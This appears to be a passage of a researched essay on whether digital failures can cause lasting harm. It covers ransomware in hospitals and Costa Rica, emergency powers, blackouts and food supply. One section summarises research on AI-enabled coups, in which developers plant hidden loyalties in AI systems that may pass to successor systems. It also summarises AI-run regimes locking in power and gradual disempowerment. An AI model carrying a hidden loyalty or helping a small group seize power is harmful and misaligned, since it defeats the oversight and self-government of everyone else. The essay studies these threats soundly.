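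Walls and baths fell into ruin in both France and Britain. In France, bishops and some townspeople stayed, which gave later generations a reason to build in the same place. Nothing comparable kept people at the old sites in Britain, so when towns returned centuries later, they often grew up elsewhere.

The new British sites also had easier access to navigable rivers and the coast, which helped towns to grow between 1200 and 1800. Michaels and Rauch conclude that many French towns were stuck in poor locations because of their history. Britain, which had lost its towns completely, eventually got a better network. This counts against treating an institution's survival as good in itself, although the later improvement did not help British potters who had no customers left in 450.

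### Do physical losses heal faster?

The Japanese cities and the banking crises together suggest that people rebuild physical things more readily than institutions. Cerra and Saxena's results seemed to confirm this, because output partly rebounded after civil wars but not after financial crises. The development economist Chris Blattman offered a standard explanation on his blog: when a war destroys machinery, new investment is unusually profitable and flows in once the fighting stops.

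But the civil-war rebound came largely from how Cerra and Saxena coded the data. They marked only the first year of a banking crisis but every year of a civil war, and then calculated the effect of a single marked year. Mueller shows that this could make output appear to recover in the second year of a three-year war. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduced output by 18 per cent, more than any other type of crisis in the study.

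That removes the neatest evidence for the pattern, but it doesn't establish the opposite, because civil wars burn buildings as well as wrecking governments and driving out skilled people. The Japanese comparison also has problems. Davis and Weinstein measured cities' sizes relative to one another, so every city could have regained its rank while the country remained much poorer. A banking crisis could ruin an economy without changing those ranks. Japan also rebuilt during one of the fastest booms in history, with its central government still operating under American occupation.

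A better test would compare places with similar physical damage and different institutions, and Germany comes fairly close. In a 2004 study by Steven Brakman and colleagues, bombed cities in West Germany regained their relative size after the war, while those in East Germany did not. The two states also differed in other ways, since the Soviet Union removed many East German factories. Still, the German case supports a narrower and more believable claim than the original pattern, which is that buildings return faster where institutions have survived. It leaves open whether institutions return more slowly than buildings.

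### Linear B and the return of writing

Bronze Age Greece lost a writing system, Linear B, which no builder could replace. Its palaces kept their accounts in this script, which had roughly 90 signs for syllables and others for goods such as wool and bronze. Nearly all the surviving texts are administrative records of things like rations, flocks, land holdings and chariot wheels. Scholars can distinguish the handwriting of perhaps a hundred scribes at Knossos, on Crete, and a few dozen at Pylos, on the mainland.

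Most of the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BCE, for reasons that historians still dispute, and their script, Linear B, disappeared with them. This took no ban or destruction of records, and the fires that destroyed the palaces even preserved the clay tablets by baking them hard. Without a palace, there were no rations to record and no reason to train an apprentice, so the skill could have died out within one working lifetime.

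Greeks did not write again until about the eighth century BCE, more than 400 years later. They used an alphabet adapted from that of the Phoenicians, traders from what is now Lebanon. It had far fewer signs than the old script and was easier to learn. Soon people outside any palace were scratching their names on cups, and later generations used the same letters for poems and public laws.

Whether this counts as recovery depends on what one thinks was lost. Linear B never came back, and nobody could read it until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. Greece did later get a better script, so the loss of writing was not irreversible. But the replacement took about 16 generations to arrive, so someone born in 1150 BCE would not have lived to see it. It also came from neighbours who had never stopped writing, and Greece could not have got it from them if one failure had reached everybody.

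Modern literacy is less vulnerable because billions of people can read. The closer parallel is a skill used by only one kind of employer, such as running a country's old pension software. A few hundred people might understand such a system. If their office closed and they retired, the manuals could survive but be useless, as the tablets were.

### What would differ if the cause were digital

None of these events began in software, and a digital failure could be easier or harder to recover from. It needn't follow a credit boom, so it could hit firms that were sound the day before. Such firms ought to recover better than ones that depended on bad loans. The Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020 offer some support for this, since they idled many healthy businesses without damaging their premises. American output returned to its pre-pandemic level by the middle of 2021, though only after the government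 had spent trillions of dollars to keep households and firms solvent.

Digital failures have also been much shorter than bank distress, which can last for years. Romer and Romer found that the severity and persistence of bank distress accounted for between a third and half of the variation in how badly countries did. They found little sign of a tipping point beyond which extra distress does disproportionate harm. This is evidence against the ridges that Arnscheidt and colleagues describe, at least for rich countries and for shocks of the size they have experienced since 1967. But a short trigger can still set off a long crisis, as the failure of Lehman Brothers over a weekend did.

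Recovery would depend heavily on whether governments could keep sound organisations running until the repair was complete, as Britain tried to do for Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers by guaranteeing a loan. Such lending works if officials can tell a sound firm from one that was already failing. They can use last month's accounts to do this after a simple outage, but after an integrity failure a finance ministry could face unreliable records, as happened at Synapse, for thousands of firms at once. Those firms might have only eight weeks of cash.

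## Whether a temporary disruption can give someone lasting power

A finance ministry that decides which of those firms get a loan also decides who will own their industries once the computers work again. Most ministers would gladly give up that power afterwards, so the shift would last only if someone wanted to keep the power and nobody else could stop them.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. In February 2024, ransomware shut down Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that passes bills between American clinics and insurers, and clinics all over the country stopped getting paid. One of them, the Corvallis Clinic in Oregon, was already planning a sale to Optum, another part of UnitedHealth. Because the clinic was short of cash, the two sides asked the state for an emergency exemption from a full review of the sale, and officials granted it in March. The outage probably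 spared Optum a good deal of scrutiny, and UnitedHealth still owned the clinic after billing resumed.

### From a disruption to a lasting gain

Entrenchment usually takes four steps, and only some of them need physical force.

| Step | Example | Does it need physical force? |
|---|---|---|
| The disruption weakens rivals or oversight | Judges can't open their files, or a competitor can't send bills | No |
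| Somebody gains emergency powers, control of the recovery or disputed property | A president rules by decree, or a contractor decides whose systems return first | Not for powers and contracts, but usually for land that somebody else occupies |
| Rules or ownership change | Parliament adopts a new constitution, or a registry loads a new list of owners | Not if officials go along with it |
| The gain protects itself | The winner appoints the judges who would hear a challenge | Only against people who refuse to comply |

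Profiting from a disruption is different from gaining lasting power. A company that overcharges for emergency repairs makes money, but its customers can go elsewhere next year. If the company also owns the format their data is now stored in, they may be unable to leave.

A case can still be purely digital if it involves some force at a late stage. If the police evict a family because a corrupted register names the wrong owner, the corrupted data caused the eviction. Soldiers who surround a parliament during an internet outage are different, because they could probably have done it without the outage. A reasonable test is whether the force would have succeeded without the failure. Gartzke's exception, a short outage that an army exploits, falls somewhere in between.

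### Higgs and the ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs argues that crises leave governments permanently larger than they would otherwise have been. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009), he compares ordinary politics to a river jammed with logs, because nearly every important proposal has opponents strong enough to block it. In a crisis, frightened people demand that the government act, and interest groups drop their objections to one another's plans in return for getting their own.

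Plans adopted after a disruption often predate it. Higgs describes the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as mostly a collection of powers that the Justice Department had long wanted, and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 as mostly subsidy schemes that farm lobbies had been promoting for years. If he is right, the people who gain most from a disruption are likely to be those who had a proposal ready, whether or not they caused or foresaw the disruption.

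When the crisis ends, the government gives up some of its new powers, but not enough to return to its earlier path. Some agencies survive under new names, some laws stay in force, court rulings become precedents, and voters get used to the change. Higgs adds that this happens only if the public already tends to see government as the first place to turn in an emergency.

Testing for this ratchet is hard because governments were growing anyway. Suppose state spending is 20 per cent of the economy and rising by 0.2 percentage points a year when a war pushes it to 40 per cent. Without the war, spending would have reached 22 per cent ten years later. If it instead settles at 27 per cent, the ratchet added five percentage points. If it settles at 22 per cent, there is no ratchet, although the state is larger than before the war and people could easily blame the war for that.

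The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the second case is closer to the truth. His example, quoted by Bryan Caplan on the economics site Econlib (2014), is Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet ended up with one of the largest governments in the rich world. Caplan had once considered this a devastating objection to Higgs. He then found that the Swedish government's share of national output had jumped by 25 percentage points during the Second World War, against 35 in the United States, and concluded that Sweden had gone through the crisis even though it avoided the fighting. Cowen replied under the post that Swedish spending had afterwards returned to its long-run trend, which was the opposite of what Higgs predicted. Caplan answered that the trend itself had changed in the 1930s. Higgs complained in the comments that hardly any of this concerned what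 he had claimed. On spending alone, the result depends heavily on where the trend line starts.

Even if a power gained during a disruption outlasts it, the result would usually fall short of irreversible harm. Congress began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War. Unlike American wartime rationing, which ended within two years of the war's end, withholding is still in place, but Congress could repeal it at any time. A gain in power becomes much harder to undo if it removes or disables the people who could repeal it.

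### Emergencies and democratic decline

A state of emergency can give a government lasting power because it lets the government bypass some of its normal checks. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised the figure to 75 per cent.

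These are relative risks. If, hypothetically, the chance of erosion in a normal year were 2 per cent, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 3.5 per cent, and 96.5 per cent of emergency years would still pass without any erosion. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), the two researchers' short account of their first estimate, reports 54 cases in which expert ratings showed a democracy eroding substantially or breaking down. Where an emergency coincided with significant decline, 86 per cent of the democracies eventually collapsed. That figure is easy to misread because it leaves out every emergency without significant decline.

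It is less clear whether the emergencies caused the decline. A president who already means to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, and a violent crisis could lead to both an emergency and a democratic collapse. Lührmann and Rooney's fever metaphor allows for this, since a fever can be a symptom of an illness as well as make it worse. The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers emergency powers as a route from terrorist attacks to democratic decline, but tentatively gives more weight to the growth of the state's security apparatus and the damage to democratic politics. Both can continue after the emergency has formally ended.

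The kind of crisis seems to matter too. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that states of emergency declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while those declared over domestic man-made events were. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate, and carefully written emergency laws. A failed software update is man-made, but politically it looks more like a natural disaster, because there is no group of people for the government to arrest. A hack blamed on the president's domestic opponents would be much more dangerous to democracy, even if it did less damage.

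*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) compares five countries where democracy had declined. Because it includes no other countries, it can't show how often emergencies lead to decline, but its cases show how a temporary power becomes a lasting one. Turkey declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016 and ended it in 2018. During the emergency, the government carried out mass purges and changed the constitution to give the president sweeping powers, which he kept after it ended.

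The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the study describes two emergencies, in India and South Korea, that did not give leaders lasting power. During India's emergency in the 1970s, the government amended the constitution to limit judges' power to review emergency declarations, but a later amendment reversed the change. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Protesters and parliamentary staff, helped by some hesitation among the security forces, stopped him in a single night, and he lost his office. In both countries, enough people outside the leader's control could still act.

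### Lost land registers in Cambodia and East Timor

Control of property can become entrenched without a constitutional change. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that took over Cambodia in April 1975, emptied the cities, abolished private ownership and destroyed the land registers. After Vietnamese troops drove it from Phnom Penh in January 1979, survivors returned to the city and moved into whatever houses they found, and officials often got the best ones.

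Cambodia restored private ownership of homes in 1989. A 2001 land law did not recognise any ownership from before 1979, and it offered title to people who had occupied a plot peacefully for at least five years. San Francisco's courts had also relied on peaceful possession, but most occupants there were the owners. In Phnom Penh, the Khmer Rouge had marched the owners out and many had died, so giving title to the occupants legalised the new distribution of homes.

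The disputes continued. In 2007 the authorities leased the area around Boeung Kak, a lake in Phnom Penh where some 4,000 families lived, to a developer for 99 years. Many residents believed they qualified for titles under the 2001 law, but a titling programme backed by the World Bank had left the area out. Most of them lost their homes.

East Timor voted to leave Indonesia in August 1999. Militias backed by Indonesian soldiers then burned most of the territory's buildings and drove much of the population from their homes. Most of the land records burned or went missing. Several families could now claim the same plot, one by custom, one with a Portuguese colonial title, one with an Indonesian title, and one because it had moved in after the violence. The country did not pass a general law for settling such claims until 2017. Under that law, people who claimed land by occupation alone generally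 had to show that they had occupied it since before the end of 1998, so a family that moved into an empty house during the violence of 1999 could not gain title that way.

A cut-off date of that kind is an easy way to guard against entrenchment. A government could also use one after a digital failure, as long as there was some evidence of who owned what on the chosen date.

Force was essential in both countries. Deleting files could not have emptied Phnom Penh. If a purely digital failure destroyed a land register, most families would still be living in their homes, and their neighbours could confirm it. Shares, patents and bank deposits are more vulnerable because neighbours cannot see who owns them. If somebody altered a shareholder register and the altered version survived, the new holders could, without force, vote at the next company meeting to replace the directors who might have challenged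 them.

### Costa Rica's three-year emergency

The ransomware attacks on Costa Rica's government computers that began in April 2022 are the best test of a digital trigger so far. In *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance*, a World Bank paper, Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues (2024) report that the attacks compromised almost 30 agencies over 56 days, including those responsible for taxes and social security. They estimate the cost at about $1.6 billion, or 2.3 per cent of the country's output, and say the resulting national emergency was the first any government had declared because of cyberattacks.

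President Rodrigo Chaves signed the emergency decree on 8 May, the day he took office, and the official gazette, La Gaceta (2022), published it three days later. The decree put the Presidency in charge of planning, directing and coordinating the response, and allowed every public body to transfer money to a national emergency fund. Under Costa Rican law, an emergency also lets the government bypass rigid budget rules and account for the spending later. These powers were mostly financial and administrative. The decree did not suspend elections or the courts, and it limited emergency action to what was strictly necessary and clearly connected to the attacks.

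The emergency's weak point was the set of conditions for ending it. The emergency covered everything needed to contain the attacks, fix the damage and prevent further attacks. The government could lift it only when that work and the legal phases of the emergency were complete and the national emergency commission had issued a technical opinion supporting the move. The work of preventing attacks never ends, so a president who wanted to prolong the emergency could have found a reason.

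The government eventually lifted the emergency, as Convergencialatina's *Emergency decree lifted three years after the cyberattacks* (2025) reported that May. Estado de la Nación's national research report, *Evolución, comportamiento y causas subyacentes del riesgo de desastre en Costa Rica* (2025), is consistent with this, as none of the seven emergencies it lists as in force in June 2025 concerned cyberattacks. It also cites a rule limiting the reconstruction phase of any emergency to five years. Even so, the emergency had lasted about 20 times as long as the 56-day disruption. By comparison, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), Spain's official gazette, records that the interior ministry ended an emergency in six regions on 29 April 2025, one day after a huge blackout. That blackout was not a digital failure, and it was obvious when its emergency could end because everyone could see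 when the power returned.

The emergency in Costa Rica left behind mainly bureaucracy. A later decree from the science and technology ministry, MICITT, cites the emergency decree as part of its legal basis. It sets rules for a $25 million American donation of equipment and services, including a centre to monitor public bodies' computers for attacks. NCSI's *Costa Rica*, an entry in an Estonian index of national cybersecurity, describes a National Cybersecurity Directorate in the same ministry. These new offices look like a small version of Higgs's ratchet, although the country had had an official team for responding to computer attacks since 2012, and a later government could close the offices. The attacks gave President Chaves extra powers for three years but no evident means of keeping them, and the constitution still barred him from standing for a second term in a row.

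Venezuela is a more troubling case, though it may not have involved a digital failure at all. After the presidential election of 28 July 2024, the head of the electoral council said that somebody had hacked its system. Fuenmayor Espina (2025) writes in *Consideraciones jurídicas sobre la creación del consejo nacional de ciberseguridad* that nobody has satisfactorily explained the alleged attack, and that the government then created a cybersecurity council by decree. According to El Venezolano News' *La medida inmediata que decretó Maduro para enfrentar ataques cibernéticos*, President Nicolás Maduro presented the council as protection against American aggression and said that the electoral system was still under attack.

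The electoral council declared Maduro the winner but never published results for each polling station. The opposition had collected printed tally sheets from more than 80 per cent of the voting machines, and they showed its candidate far ahead. The sheets let people check the result without access to the computers, but Maduro stayed in office with the support of the security forces until American troops captured him in January 2026. If the hack was invented, he benefited from claiming a system failure that outsiders could not check.

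### Could AI make a seizure of power last?

South Korea's president failed partly because some of the people he relied on hesitated. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, a handful of people might be able to seize power.

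"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems built to obey him personally. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or government then adopted, and those systems might pass the loyalty on if they helped to build their successors. Or a small group could have sole use of the most capable AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy while everyone else relied on weaker versions. The paper proposes rules against building AI that is loyal to one person, audits that search for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems.

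Planting a hidden loyalty changes only software and hurts nobody at the time, but if that software controls an army's autonomous weapons, whoever it is loyal to can later use them. They would have no force to use without the compromised software, so this would count as a purely digital failure with physical consequences. A coup of this kind wouldn't require an outage, though the confusion of a week without working communications would probably make it easier.

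Someone who took power during a temporary disruption would still have to hold it indefinitely. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider how this would change with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do essentially all the mental work that people do. Regimes have ended because rulers died, successors wanted something different, officials drifted from their instructions, or outsiders and rebels defeated them. An institution run by AI could avoid much of this. It could store its goals exactly, using the error-correcting methods that already protect digital files. Its AI staff would not age, and supervisors could check each one against stored originals and reset any that had drifted. Copies in many places would protect it from local disasters. If the founders' instructions were unclear, it might be able to consult simulations of their minds.

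They conclude that it would be technically feasible for such an institution to pursue the same aims for millions of years, perhaps much longer, but only under demanding conditions. The AI would have to pursue the goals it was given, and the institution would need enough economic and military power that no outsider could overthrow it, which a coup in one medium-sized country would not provide.

The obvious objection is that every past empire and dictatorship either ended or has lasted only a tiny fraction of that time. Suppose a regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling in any year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is then 0.98<sup>n</sup>, or 36 per cent for 50 years, 13 per cent for a century and about 1 in 24,000 for five centuries. If AI reduced the yearly risk to one in a million, the regime would have a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. History is good evidence that no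 ruler has got the risk near that low, but it is much weaker evidence about rulers whose staff never die or change their minds, because none have existed.

Rivals are a better reason for doubt, because they would act before the regime was secure. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years before the Soviet Union tested its own, which it had built partly by copying the American design. Other governments would have strong reasons to steal or imitate a decisive AI system, or to attack before it was finished. Their chances would depend on how fast the leader was pulling ahead. A six-month lead means little if progress is slow, but it could be decisive if AI is improving itself and each month's gain is larger than the last.

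Few digital disruptions have had a lasting beneficiary, which also counts against the entrenchment argument. Nobody is known to have gained lasting power over others from the CrowdStrike or AWS failures, and the attackers who wiped Kyivstar's servers did not capture a province while the phones were down. The Corvallis sale was minor and already planned, and Maduro had the security forces behind him. There may be more cases like Corvallis, because quiet commercial gains are easy to miss, but a large shift in power would be hard to overlook. The worry about AI therefore rests mainly on an argument about how future systems could work, and only slightly on the record of past failures.

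### Losing influence without a crash

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a plot or an outage. It argues that institutions serve people partly because of votes and laws, but also because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. If AI fills more and more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to act on what people want.

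In a hypothetical country, the government gets 75 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half of all workers go on strike, it loses 37.5 per cent of its revenue and has to negotiate. Thirty years later, most revenue comes from companies that run on AI, and wage taxes supply only 10 per cent. The same strike now costs the government 5 per cent of its revenue. Workers still have the right to strike, but striking achieves very little.

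Kulveit and colleagues argue that such losses would reinforce one another. Companies that hardly depend on workers could lobby for rules that favour more automation, and a government that relied on those companies for money would be inclined to listen. AI-made news and entertainment might also shape what voters thought to ask for. Ordinary competition would be enough to cause all this, even if no AI sought power. A company that kept its human staff out of principle would lose business to one that didn't, and a country might fall behind its rivals in the same way.

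Engineers restore a database from a copy made before the fault, but here no fault occurred. The software did what its owners wanted on every day of those thirty years, and each decision to automate an office was lawful and probably saved money. Reinstalling the old software would not bring back the workers who once did the job or the government's need for their taxes. People would have to rebuild those relationships deliberately, at some expense, after losing much of the influence they would need to demand it.

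For the same reason, gradual disempowerment is doubtful evidence that a digital failure can do irreversible harm. If the software works, it is hard to say that anything digital failed. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the part of Sienicki and Sienicki's identity that covers permanent outcomes without a catastrophe.

Critics can fairly reply that people often keep influence after others stop needing their work. Politicians court pensioners, for example, because they vote and own property. If everyone owned shares in the companies that ran on AI, or a government taxed those companies and paid everyone an income, the whole population might be in a similar position. But the comparison offers limited reassurance, because pensioners live in states that still depend on millions of working people, many of whom expect to draw a pension themselves.

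AI might also help people defend their interests. A tenant with a free and competent AI lawyer is harder to push around than one with no lawyer, and voters could use AI to work out how a 900-page bill would affect them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if this help is too weak or comes too late to offset the pressure from competition. They give reasons to expect that but don't estimate how likely it is. Governments have also restrained competition before, for instance by banning child labour, even though each industry that relied on children could argue that a ban would help its rivals.

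The nearest historical evidence comes from oil-rich countries. Governments funded by oil need their taxpayers less, and many of them have been unresponsive and hard to remove, which fits the argument. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a settled democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the income in a public fund. But Norway also kept taxing its workers heavily, so its history doesn't show what happens to a democracy whose government can do without them.

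## Whether harm to people can outrun the repair

People without medical care or running water can suffer lasting harm within hours or days, whereas workers might lose their bargaining power over thirty years. Whether engineers can prevent the faster harm depends on how the repair time compares with the reserve time, which is how long people can cope without the service.

### The odds of running out

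Take a region with 14 days of reserves and a failure that stops all new supplies. Nobody knows in advance how long the repair will take, so assume that repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which engineers have the same chance of finishing on any given day however long they have already worked. If the average repair takes m days, the chance that it outlasts R days of reserves is

P(repair takes longer than R) = e<sup>−R/m</sup>

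With an average of 5 days, this is e<sup>−2.8</sup>, or about 6 per cent. With an average of 20 days it is e<sup>−0.7</sup>, or about 50 per cent.

| Average repair time | 7 days of reserves | 14 days of reserves | 28 days of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 20 days | 70% | 50% | 25% |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the reserves. The formula also implies that a repair that outlasts the reserves will do so by m days on average. Most people would survive five extra days without food deliveries, though miserably, but many would die if they went that long without water.

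The exponential assumption is probably too optimistic. If engineers have failed for two months, the problem is probably harder than anyone realised on the first day, so very long repairs may be more common than the formula implies. The two times also affect each other, because repair crews need fuel, food and telephones too.

In other ways the model underestimates how long people can hold out. People ration, and if they halve their consumption from the first day, 14 days of reserves will last 28. They also improvise, for example by delivering water by tanker, although they can do less of this once staff have forgotten the manual methods. Service also tends to return in stages. If a third of normal supplies return on day 5, the remaining nine days of stock will last 13.5 days.

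*Integrated Infrastructure*, a stress test by Kelly, Leverett and colleagues (2016) at Cambridge, describes a scenario with this sort of partial service. Sabotage causes rolling blackouts across south-east England in winter. They last three weeks in the mildest version and twelve in the worst, and affect 9 to 13 million electricity customers. Power returns to each area within hours and then fails again. Households can charge phones and cook between cuts, but water and sewage services stop during each cut, and elderly people in unheated homes are at risk. The sabotage involves planted hardware, so the scenario isn't purely digital, and Kelly and colleagues stress that it is not a forecast.

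The risk of running out also depends on how evenly supplies are distributed. If half the region's households have 2 days of supplies and the other half have 26, the average is still 14. But with a 5-day average repair, the first group has a 67 per cent chance of running out and the second about 0.5 per cent. The average risk is therefore 34 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if households shared their supplies equally.

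### Deaths in hospitals and on failed emergency calls

Reserve times are shortest in medicine, and researchers have measured some of the resulting deaths. They had no strong reason to expect a clear answer, because many studies find that American hospitals overtreat patients, and a week of fewer tests and procedures might have done little harm.

*Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, links a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. It identifies 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021 that affected 163 hospitals, about 4 per cent of the national total. It compares each attacked hospital with others in the same state but outside its local market, because nearby hospitals would take in its diverted patients.

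Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) gives the main results from the final version of the study, which an economics journal published in 2026. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. In-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 per cent among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Looking only at patient numbers would miss these deaths and make the hospitals' recovery seem complete.

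ThreatDown, a security company's blog, quotes an earlier estimate of the resulting deaths. Normally about 3 in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients die in hospital, and during an attack about 4 in 100 do. That came to between 42 and 67 extra deaths over the six years. The true total is presumably higher, since the estimate leaves out younger people and anyone with private insurance.

Neighbouring hospitals did much to limit the harm. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two nearby emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases (American Hospital Association, 2023). McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients, and found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to those hospitals.

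If every American hospital were attacked at once, simply scaling up the upper estimate would give 67 / 0.04, or about 1,700 deaths among Medicare patients. That is surely too low, because no neighbouring hospital could help. Ten times as many deaths would be a national disaster, but still far below civilizational scale.

Attributing a particular death to an attack is harder than detecting a rise in average mortality. SecureWorld (2024) describes a lawsuit over a baby's death, which alleged negligent care at a hospital hit by ransomware. The hospital denied responsibility, and the two sides settled out of court.

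Failed emergency calls raise the same difficulty. In June 2021 a software fault at Orange, the French phone company, stopped thousands of calls from reaching emergency services, and officials investigated several deaths. In September 2025 a botched firewall upgrade at Optus, an Australian phone company, blocked hundreds of emergency calls over about half a day. Officials linked at least two deaths to the failure. Police thought it had probably not contributed to the death of a baby, because his grandmother had quickly called on another phone. Somebody whose heart has stopped has a reserve time of only a few minutes, so a repair hours later comes too late, but a second phone on another network may help.

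Purely digital failures have therefore already done irreversible harm to the people who died and to their families, but the known deaths are few and the services came back.

### Long blackouts and civil unrest

Most households can manage without electricity for longer than a hospital can manage without its records. A blackout counts as purely digital if software shuts down a grid and leaves the equipment intact. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) asked whether a hostile state could use a blackout to set off riots. He looked mainly at blackouts with other causes, because no purely digital one has affected tens of millions of people.

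| Blackout | Without power | Duration | Unrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 1977 | 9 million people | 25 hours | Serious rioting |
| North-eastern US and Canada, 2003 | 50 million people | At least 29 hours | None |
| Western Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | 230,000 people | 1–6 hours | None reported |
| Louisiana, Hurricane Ida, 2021 | Over a million households | More than a week for many | None |

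Johansmeyer's most striking case of a blackout without unrest is Louisiana after Hurricane Ida. In the year before Ida, the state had been through another major hurricane and the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the outage came in extreme heat, when food and water were hard to get. New York in 1977 was the exception, and riots caused perhaps 80 per cent of the economic damage there. A blackout in the same city in 1965 had passed without unrest. Johansmeyer concludes that unrest depends on whether people already have serious grievances and feel they have little to lose. He counts only 22 cases of unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970, but other researchers have counted 176 and 225.

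He also doubts that a cyberattack could keep the power off for a week or more, since there would be few broken poles and wires to replace. But the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that such an attack could cut power for days in most of the affected places and for up to several weeks in others. In April 2022, attackers targeted Ukraine's grid with malicious software designed to hinder the restoration of power. The attack failed, but about 2 million people might have lost electricity if it had worked. That November, conventional strikes cut off power to 4.5 million people.

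Johansmeyer admits that he has no direct case to study and that nearly all his evidence is American, so it may not apply everywhere. His three main cases were chosen because they were extreme, so they can't establish how often unrest follows a blackout. But they are good evidence against the idea that people turn on one another as soon as the power goes out. During the 2003 blackout, New Yorkers held parties on their doorsteps and restaurants sold off their food cheaply.

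Unrest is a poor measure of lasting harm, though. Neither Ida nor the February 2021 winter storm in Texas led to riots. Ida killed more than 80 people directly or indirectly, some of them through heat exhaustion. The winter storm left parts of the state without power for up to five days, and hundreds of people died from cold, carbon monoxide poisoning or worsening illness.

Johansmeyer notes that after a natural disaster, unaffected regions quickly send help. Louisiana's repair crews and supplies came partly from states that still had power. A common-cause failure that shut down many grids at once could leave few regions able to help, and none of his cases involves such a failure.

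### Food when the power stays off

A week's blackout seldom starves anyone, but a longer one would interrupt every stage between the farm and the shop. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, modelled this with five linked infrastructures: the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the human workforce. Their system-dynamics model follows stocks and flows over time and lets a shortage in one part restrict the others. For example, lorries need diesel, and the pumps that deliver it need electricity. Drivers may also stop going to work if their families are short of food.

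Blouin and colleagues checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and report that it predicted the effects on food reasonably well. According to Chatham House's *Reforming Venezuela's electricity sector* (2021), blackouts had been getting worse for nearly a decade before that year's week-long outage. Many Venezuelans therefore had practice at coping, and food was already scarce. The test is useful, but it can't show whether the model is right about the sixth month of a blackout in the United States.

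They then ran two scenarios for the United States. In the first, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, and engineers restore it within a few weeks or months. Food consumption drops substantially, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if food were shared fairly. In the second, somebody detonates a nuclear weapon high above the country, producing an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can burn out electrical equipment across a continent. Recovery takes a year, and famine could follow.

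The difference comes from how long the repair takes compared with how long the stored food lasts. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, estimate that the world has only a few months' worth of stored food. If that means 90 days, the race formula gives a 5 per cent chance that food runs out before the repair is finished when the average repair takes 30 days, and a 78 per cent chance when it takes a year. Blouin and colleagues' model is far more detailed, but its results depend mainly on the same comparison.

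Fair sharing is a large assumption, especially after a digital failure. Warehouses might hold enough food for everybody while payment systems were down and officials had no working register for issuing ration cards. A government could still hand out food at schools to whoever turned up, as many have done in wars, but it would need a way to transport the food there.

Blouin's and Denkenberger's groups both include people from ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes preparation for such catastrophes and so has some interest in taking them seriously. ALLFED (2024) quotes an anonymous reviewer who praised the food study as "exploratory modeling", which seems a fair description.

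The same research community has also produced some of the more hopeful work. *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* concludes that people could grow enough food for the whole world without industry by feeding fewer crops to animals, wasting less, planting more beans and peas to fertilise the soil, and burning wood from landfills for nutrients. *Non-food needs if industry is disabled* finds that nearly everyone could have water, heating and transport in the short and medium term, partly by using ships converted to sail to move people to where the food is. These studies show what is technically possible, but Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that only a few thousand people have heard of such methods and that many of them are untested.

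### When software breaks machines

Damage from an electromagnetic pulse takes longer to repair than damage from a cyberattack because the pulse destroys equipment. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, a study of how crops would fare after a global loss of infrastructure, says that large power transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce. Software that could wreck transformers across a country would bring Blouin and colleagues' cyberattack scenario much closer to their pulse scenario.

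Software has damaged machines before, though on a small scale. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges. In the 2007 Aurora test, American government researchers wrecked a large diesel generator in Idaho using only digital commands. Neither was a purely digital failure, because the first harm was physical. But the sceptics' argument starts from the claim that the plant survives, and both cases show that this is not guaranteed.

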